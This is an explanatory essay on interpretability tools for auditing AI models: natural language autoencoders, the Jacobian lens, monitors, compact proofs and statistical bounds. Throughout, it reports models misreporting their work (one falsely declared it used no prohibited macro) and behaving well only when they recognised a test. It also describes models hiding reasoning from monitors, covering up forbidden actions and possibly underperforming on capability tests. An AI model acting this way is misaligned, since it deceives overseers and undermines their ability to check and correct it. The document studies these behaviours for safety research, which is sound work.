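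In other auditing games, investigators who never looked inside the model have done better. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In most of their settings, the best method was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The investigating agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Some tools that gave good evidence when tested alone didn't help the agent find the hidden behaviour. These models had learned to deny their secrets when asked directly, but that leaves other ways to elicit the secrets in conversation. Tools that look inside the model might have a larger advantage if the model hid its behaviour more thoroughly, but this is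 a guess.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two further copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training works as follows:

1. The original model reads ordinary text. The researchers save its residual stream x at one token and one layer, scaled to length 1.
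2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which x takes the place of one word's vector, and writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that x came from, reads z and produces an estimate x̂.
4. The researchers adjust both copies to reduce the average of ‖x − x̂‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, since its error depends smoothly on its weights. The verbalizer's choice of words doesn't vary smoothly, so the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes successful outputs more likely. If two descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first.

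The researchers report the share of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text left 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers started training the two copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the summaries came from prompting Claude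 to imagine what a language model would attend to at that point in a text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

This is a purely population-level account, because the verbalizer takes the whole vector as input at once and nobody can tell which part of the vector led to which sentence.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in 2026 while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions often mentioned the language the model later used and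 rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search confirmed the suspicion without relying on the autoencoder, whose individual descriptions are open to doubt.

A second case concerned honesty. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool for running code, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported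 the finding that the model already had its own answer, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the start and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The graph doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead anyone, which would matter most to an auditor.

During the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers found that it had used a macro in a training task that prohibited them and had added a line declaring that it had used none. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model had not written that this was its intent.

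Researchers can also intervene by editing a description. They run the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, subtract one result from the other, and add the difference to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 tends to end a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and similar words in the description made it rhyme on "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

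In another test, the user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, and had more effect than a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit didn't insert the word the researchers wanted to see. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

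### Fluent descriptions with false details

The descriptions contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce them. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens.

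The training objective helps to explain this. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.10 when the verbalizer names the right dynasty and the right king, 0.15 when it names the right dynasty but the wrong king, and 0.40 when it names no dynasty. A verbalizer that can't identify the king still does much better by naming one, if the name conveys the right dynasty. The measurements are consistent with this, though noisy. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false statements on the right subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones.

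The rules of thumb above come only from statements about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input, unlike a statement that the model "suspects a trick". *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, calls it "implausible" rather than false to describe a baking recipe as a text about dogs, because the model might conceivably have been computing something about dogs.

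### The auditing game without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on the model that pleases reward models, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder at the same layer, using only general text that excluded the Oxford documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the success rates for agents that couldn't see the training data.

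| Material available to the agent | Success in finding the motive |
|---|---|
| No training data, without natural language autoencoder | Under 3%, even with other interpretability tools |
| No training data, with natural language autoencoder | 12 to 15% |
| Only the early training text, including the Oxford documents | Search alone did well, and the autoencoder added nothing |
| All training data | Higher with the natural language autoencoder, but not reliably higher with the sparse one |

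The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. The agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the early text. They seem to have assumed the flaw came from later training and searched that data.

An agent that succeeds in 13% of runs will succeed at least once in ten independent runs about 75% of the time. But someone then has to recognise a correct report among as many as nine wrong ones. The rate also can't be compared with Bricken's 13%, because the two studies used different agents and software.

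The result is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers thought the grading rules had given too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. That may be fair, but it favours the tool they were testing. The autoencoder also helped the agent only to connect the odd behaviours to a motive, not to find more of them.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights also contained the Oxford study. An auditor would also start from a copy when examining a real model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the result as a way to extract information stored in the flawed model. But the result doesn't show how much of that information came from the activations and how much from the verbalizer's weights. Giving the same verbalizer activations from a model without the flaw would help to separate the two. If its descriptions still mentioned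 reward-model bias, an auditor would have to discount many of them.

### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a simpler way to put whole activation vectors into words in 2026. An older method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream x at a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which converts the stream into a score for each word:

scores = Ux

This assumes that the middle layer already stores a word in the form that the last layer uses. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers will do to x. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The researchers compute it at many token positions, average the results into one table J, and use

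scores = UJx

Suppose the stream has two entries. A middle layer stores "rabbit" in the first, and the final step reads "rabbit" from the second. For x = (1, 0), the logit lens gives "rabbit" a score of 0. If later layers copy 0.8 of the first entry into the second, J includes that effect, so the score computed with J is 0.8.

The averaging is also the weak point. If later layers add 0.8 in half of all contexts and subtract 0.8 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens misses the word. In October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions give very noisy Jacobians, so they sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a separate table to each, and learned how much weight to give each cluster. In practice the weighting mostly discarded the bad clusters. The new lens was better at showing the intermediate steps in a model's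 reasoning, but it still uses a single table for each layer, so it can still miss effects that reverse with context.

Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, describes the lens as "Revealing a Global Workspace in Language Models". "Global workspace" refers to a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and content becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. The residual stream is an obvious candidate for a similar workspace because every later layer can read it. However, the lens is built to pick out content that can influence the model's words. To show that this content is shared, researchers must also find that changing it affects several different later processes.

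An advantage of the lens for an audit is that its output can't be a made-up story, since the lens only multiplies the activation by fixed tables. But it gives separate words where a natural language autoencoder gives sentences, so the auditor has to infer the connection between "grader" and "hide". *You can see inside the model now, you still can't trust it*, an article from the design company ZURB, reports a warning from Tom McGrath of Goodfire that something may be present even if the lens doesn't show it, and that an audit needs a stronger guarantee.

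### Single units as working tools

Shone and Dunlap had argued that many MLP units are readable. In the second part of their study, published in November 2026, they tested single units on the same kinds of task: detecting a property, steering the model, and helping an auditor. Classifiers trained on labelled examples beat the units at some of the detection tasks.

A linear probe on a layer's units should do at least as well as any single unit when labels are plentiful, because it can copy that unit by giving all the others a weight of zero, and it can usually do better by using some of them to cancel noise. Units are more useful when nobody has labelled examples, because an auditor can find an existing unit by searching the descriptions. Steering with a unit is also easy to interpret, since the researcher adds a vector that the model itself produces. But if a behaviour depends on many units,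 as recalling a fact usually does, steering with one of them may have little effect.

### Few comparisons on equal terms

Two sets of trials give fair comparisons, both between population-level tools. The auditing game compared a natural language autoencoder with a sparse autoencoder at the same layer. Earlier trials compared probes with sparse autoencoders, and the probes mostly did better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared ways of building an activation oracle, a model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Starting from a trained verbalizer worked better than starting from the plain model. Starting from a model trained to reproduce the words just before the activation took less compute and often worked about as well. Rewording the question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%, and some of them gave confident answers that were made up. A direct question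 can also hint at its answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the oracle could guess "yes" without using the activation, whereas the verbalizer brought up Russian without such a hint.

There seems to be no published trial in which the same investigators examined the same flawed models with a natural language autoencoder, the Jacobian lens, attribution graphs and single units in turn. Circuit accounts in particular have no separately measured success rate at finding hidden flaws. In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers used a circuit to check an idea they already had. That may well be the best use for a method that takes so much work, but nobody has measured how often such checks catch a wrong idea.

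### Models that recognise a test

The most consequential use of these tools so far has been to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

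The difference matters because a model's score on tests it recognises may not apply outside them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 8% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.8%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, it will misbehave there 8% of the time, ten times the measured rate.

The 8% isn't the true rate either. The vector only partly suppressed the awareness, which would make the figure too low. Steering can also disrupt a model in other ways, which could make it too high. Nanda and colleagues call such possible side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Still, the experiment gave good reason to distrust the 0%. The most successful vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

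Natural language autoencoders let researchers look for awareness of being tested that a model never puts into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model grade the autoencoder's descriptions for those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never expressed any suspicion. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

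The method flags a transcript if any of 50 descriptions is positive, which could produce many false alarms. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. If it wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions at random, the method would flag about 78% of all transcripts. It flagged few ordinary conversations, so false alarms are much rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's use of its coding tool, the method flagged two, both discussions about designing tests. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise level. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so I would put little weight on results only slightly above 4%.

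They also checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to seem more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise. These results make it unlikely that the descriptions are simply invented, but the researchers acknowledge that the percentages can't be read as probabilities. In the blackmail test, where an engineer plans to shut the model down, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

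The measure also doesn't separate awareness that changes a model's behaviour from awareness that doesn't. One description it counted merely noted that a task fitted the format of SWE-bench. A model can recognise a familiar set of programming problems without behaving any differently, but recognising a blackmail scenario as a test could change what it does. To find out which kind of awareness affects a result, researchers have to suppress it and rerun the test, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

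### Google DeepMind gives up on complete reverse engineering

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They used the Sonnet 4.5 case to explain the change. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

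Their reasons were partly technical. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors that did not seem to be going away. Self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning, use tools and interact over many turns, which adds steps that a diagram of one pass through the network leaves out.

The team also criticized its own methods. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct the activations. Eliminating the reconstruction error would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what merely reducing it made possible. The team learned far more from practical tasks, such as its disappointing trial of features for detecting harmful requests and similarly poor results on removing knowledge from a model. It still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding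 things that nobody thought to look for.

The argument also depends partly on how soon the team expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The team thinks there is a serious chance of it within two to five years, and wants its own work to be useful within about ten. Someone who expects it to take much longer will find slow basic research more attractive, though Nanda and colleagues argue that such research also needs regular tests against reality.

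Practical tasks can also mislead. Their own example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every lie that a model plans without writing out the plan.

### Anthropic's change and its monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but tractable to translate its internal activity into text.

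Some of the pressure for these trials came from how the models were behaving. Developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know why, and often couldn't find out from the outputs alone.

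Anthropic now runs monitors based on these text-producing tools on its production models. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. They can still be useful as a backup to other checks. If a monitor that reads outputs misses 20% of harmful actions and one that reads activations misses 50%, together they miss 10%, provided their misses are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same carefully hidden actions, the second adds much less.

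Compute limits how much text such monitors can cover. The natural language autoencoder of May 2026 generated about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Developers can run probes, which need little compute, on everything and generate descriptions only where a probe flags something, but such a system will miss whatever the probes miss. Sparse-autoencoder features often serve as the probes. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread say they typically look for active features in a troubling transcript, then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to draw a circuit.

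The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful may get worse as AI develops.

### The case for taking models apart

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the best-known argument for the older programme. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and the number of possible jailbreaks is huge. If developers could see how a model works, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. A collection of good leads can't do this, because an attacker needs only one route that the investigators missed.

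This also explains why short practical trials may undervalue the programme. Useful leads help an auditor roughly in proportion to their number, but a diagram of half of a model's mechanisms doesn't rule out any harmful behaviour, since the other half could still produce it. Most of the benefit would come once the diagram was nearly complete. Critics can fairly answer that a hopeless project would also show little benefit early on, and nobody has shown that a nearly complete diagram is achievable for a large model. Nanda and colleagues don't call for the work to stop, but they regard it as one bet among several and think an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

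The practical tools have also relied on the older work more than their success rates suggest. Lindsey and colleagues had found the layer where the flawed model represented reward-model bias, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder at that layer. The output of one trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea the auditor needed to find. The rhyming experiment also depended on the layer. Replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited text consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where earlier circuit work had located the planning. The same replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6, where nobody had done that work.

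Some information may never appear in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though methods that analyse its internal parts can detect it.

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full time on the older programme. Other researchers are trying to describe mechanisms with the newer tools. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a natural language transcoder, which would describe how several layers change the activations rather than what the activations contain at one point. An accurate description of the change might still not reveal the method, because different algorithms can reach the same answers, as they do in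 the clock and pizza networks.

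## Proofs, statistical bounds and limits on what can be shown

Trials with planted flaws measure how often a tool finds them. A safety guarantee also has to cover flaws nobody planted and inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can try to prove such a guarantee from a model's weights, or they can test a sample of cases and calculate how bad the rest could be.

### Proving that a small transformer is accurate

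In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove a claim about its performance. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of inputs.

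A computer can establish that figure by running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This proof is valid and requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the list would multiply the possible inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues wanted compact proofs, which need much less computation because they use knowledge of how the network works.

The network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in a list of one 20 and three 19s, the 20 gets about 53% of the attention.

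Because the head averages what it copies, the network can't do worse on a varied list than on the worst of some simpler lists, each containing at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. For the list 5, 3, 20, 7, the simpler lists are those made from 20, 7 and 5 and those made from 20, 7 and 3. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. This reduces the number of combinations the computer has to consider from 64⁴ to around 64³. Shorter proofs also use the fact that the head gives more weight to larger numbers, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group.

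| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. Only the accuracy that the proof can guarantee goes down.

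### Worst cases that add up

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace the unexplained activity with its average, but in a proof they must use the values that would do the most harm.

Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two contributions, which are +5 and −3 if the last number is even, and −3 and +5 if it is odd. The lead is always 2, but a proof that takes the worst value of each contribution separately has to allow for −6. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the part that both contributions share into one of them before taking the worst case. Without that step, the guarantee fell from 70% to 35%.

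The researchers had no such remedy for errors with no visible pattern. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and one pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

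This would get worse in a deep model. If each of 50 steps has an unexplained error of 10% in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the result will typically be off by a factor of about two, and in the worst case by a factor of 117.

Unlike a circuit diagram or a label, though, a proof of this kind remains valid even if the explanation behind it is partly wrong, because mistakes only lower the accuracy it guarantees. An auditor therefore doesn't have to know which of many well-fitting explanations is right. Researchers can also use the bound to grade an explanation. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks in which the single attention pattern was more dominant.

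The guarantee covers only average accuracy, however. With a bound of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 inputs, and an adversary could look for them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied this method to networks with one hidden layer that combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Published compact proofs still seem to cover only small networks trained on one exactly defined task. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst cases with typical ones, for instance by assuming that errors are unrelated unless someone finds a connection. That might scale better, but it would give an estimate rather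 than a proof, and an attacker would look for inputs that make the errors add up.

### What 300 tests can show

Statistical bounds require no explanation of the model at all. Suppose a monitor catches all 300 harmful transcripts in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is 0.99%. So at 95% confidence, the miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a miss give an upper limit of 3/n. A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a miss.

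The cases also have to be independent. If an evaluator produced the 300 transcripts by rewording ten scenarios 30 times each, and the monitor reacts the same way to every rewording, the test contains only ten independent cases and the limit is 26%.

Above all, the limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If a tenth of future cases are of a new kind that the monitor always misses, its overall miss rate will be at least 10%, and the 300 tests will not reveal this. A sample can also be too small to contain a rare behaviour. If a million ordinary conversations include no harmful ones, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million are harmful. A model that holds 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 300 harmful ones. A backdoor triggered only by one particular phrase would probably never appear in the sample.

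Statistical bounds from testing require the test cases to be a fair sample of later use, and that condition fails when an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a monitor misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who tries 300 unrelated approaches has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. The condition also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them but differently elsewhere. Optimising a model against an activation monitor can also weaken the monitor, so an error rate measured beforehand may no longer hold.

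An explanation of the model could make the condition more believable. If researchers had shown that every kind of deception in a model depends on one variable, and that the monitor reads that variable, the monitor's results on one kind of lie would be evidence about the others. The lie detectors in Liars' Bench missed some kinds of lie, so nobody can assume this yet.

### The cost of finding a circuit

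Circuit accounts have a limit that better instruments wouldn't remove. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how computationally hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in an MLP, treating each neuron as a separate part.

One version of the problem is to find, for a given network and a single input, a circuit no larger than a set size that gives the network's output by itself. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Even 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible subsets.

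A safety guarantee usually needs a circuit that matches the network on every input, which is harder to find than one that matches on a single input. Running a proposed circuit once isn't enough to check it, because it could fail on some other input. Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest possible size. The problem remains hard for shallow networks.

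Some more modest searches are easy. A researcher can find neurons that fire above a threshold for every picture in one set and below it for every picture in another by running the pictures and checking each neuron's response. Quian Quiroga's team found concept cells in roughly this way. A researcher can also easily find a circuit that works on one input and includes at least one neuron it can't do without, for example by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back. But such a circuit may contain any number of neurons that do nothing useful.

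Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automatic method works much like this, testing components one at a time and dropping each one whose removal hardly changes the behaviour. They think this helps explain why the circuits it finds can look convincing on the test inputs but fail on others.

They also studied redundancy, which matters because of self-repair. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of candidate parts is manageable when there are few of them. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, but 50 have about 10¹⁵.

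These results apply mainly to circuit accounts, and most strongly to those meant to hold for all inputs. They don't apply to single-unit labels, because such labels are weaker claims. The proofs concern sets of neurons, so they don't show how hard it is to find a useful direction in state space. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already proved a similar result for explaining minds by neural circuits. They found that the task stays hard, and hard to approximate, even without the practical obstacles that experimenters face.

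These complexity results concern the worst case. Programs for solving NP-complete problems do well on many practical examples, and trained networks might likewise have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues read the evidence so far as pointing the other way. A researcher with a good hypothesis can also check it instead of searching, as Nanda's team did for modular addition. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a fast search method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined. But if the complexity results apply, no fast method can be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

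### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

Population accounts have a different weakness. Researchers who think a network carries out some algorithm often test the idea with a method called causal abstraction:

1. Write down the algorithm, including its intermediate variables. For example, to decide whether two pairs are alike in containing matching items, it might first check whether a equals b and whether c equals d.
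2. Find an alignment map that translates the network's activations into those variables.
3. Replace one variable with its value from another input, and translate the result back into activations.
4. Let the network finish, and count how often its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The alignment map is usually linear, so each variable occupies a direction or a flat subspace. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can take any form, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can match any algorithm perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output.

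For example, suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when a light and a tone are both off, 0.4 for the light alone, 0.7 for the tone alone and 0.9 for both. The unit has not computed exclusive-or, and no single cut-off separates the middle two values from the outer two. But a lookup table can translate 0.4 and 0.7 as "one signal" and the others as "none or both". Anyone who uses this table to interpret the unit would credit the network with a computation that the table performs.

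The experiments support this. In language models with random weights, Sutter and colleagues found non-linear maps that scored 100% on the "Mary and John" task. They also matched the task's algorithm to trained models too small to solve it. Later in training, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so a map's complexity is somewhat informative, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

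The theorem does not apply if maps must be linear, and claims about named units are even more restricted. But the linearity requirement needs its own justification. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), however, reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables take up several dimensions. The paper also notes that neuroscientists, who usually fit linear maps from brain recordings to models, disagree about whether such maps are too permissive or too strict.

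The theorem is about interventions, so it doesn't apply directly to a natural language autoencoder. But a similar worry remains, because a verbalizer is a large non-linear network, and some of what it writes may come from its own computation rather than the model's.

### The argument for studying models from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and that scientists don't understand such systems by starting from the parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start from representations spread over many units and put fewer resources into tracing circuits.

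Their best argument is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would hardly need to be so large. A short explanation will therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Gross and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale, where simpler descriptions of their networks supported much weaker guarantees.

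But the argument also counts against population accounts, because a single direction for honesty is a far shorter description than a circuit, and steering vectors have failed on many individual inputs. A guarantee also doesn't require explaining everything a model does. For example, a complicated program may never output a number above 10 simply because its last step caps the result. Nobody knows whether a large model's honesty could have such a simple explanation.

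The comparison with weather also has limits. Averages work for air because its molecules are largely interchangeable, and physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of the molecules. The parts of a trained network have different functions, and knowing the functions of particular attention heads led researchers to the "@@" test on line breaks. Forecasters also give probabilities rather than guarantees.

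Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, and some of their examples are strong. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Their BERT example is weaker, because the "neurons" in that study were entries of the residual stream. Models often keep working after losing whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take to mean that individual parts reveal little. The reason may only be that other parts can take over, as happened when Jeurissen's team silenced LIP in monkeys.

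Their verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even in May 2025, because Merullo's team had already used one circuit to repair another. It has held up better as advice about priorities, and Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both since turned away from complete reverse engineering.

### What evaluators accept as grounds for low risk

Developers release models without a proof of safety, so outside evaluators have to judge weaker evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed examples. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, most of them about likelihood. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of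 misalignment. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

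Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

An argument from limited ability doesn't require anyone to explain a model's motives or find its circuits, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever it wants. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and it depends on tests that a model could deliberately fail. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. Evaluation awareness was already central to METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR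 (2026) doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough.

The same basis is already weaker for another risk, that AI will speed up research and development, including the development of AI itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study published the same day, leaves out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic redacted this evidence,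 saying that it could help other developers move faster.
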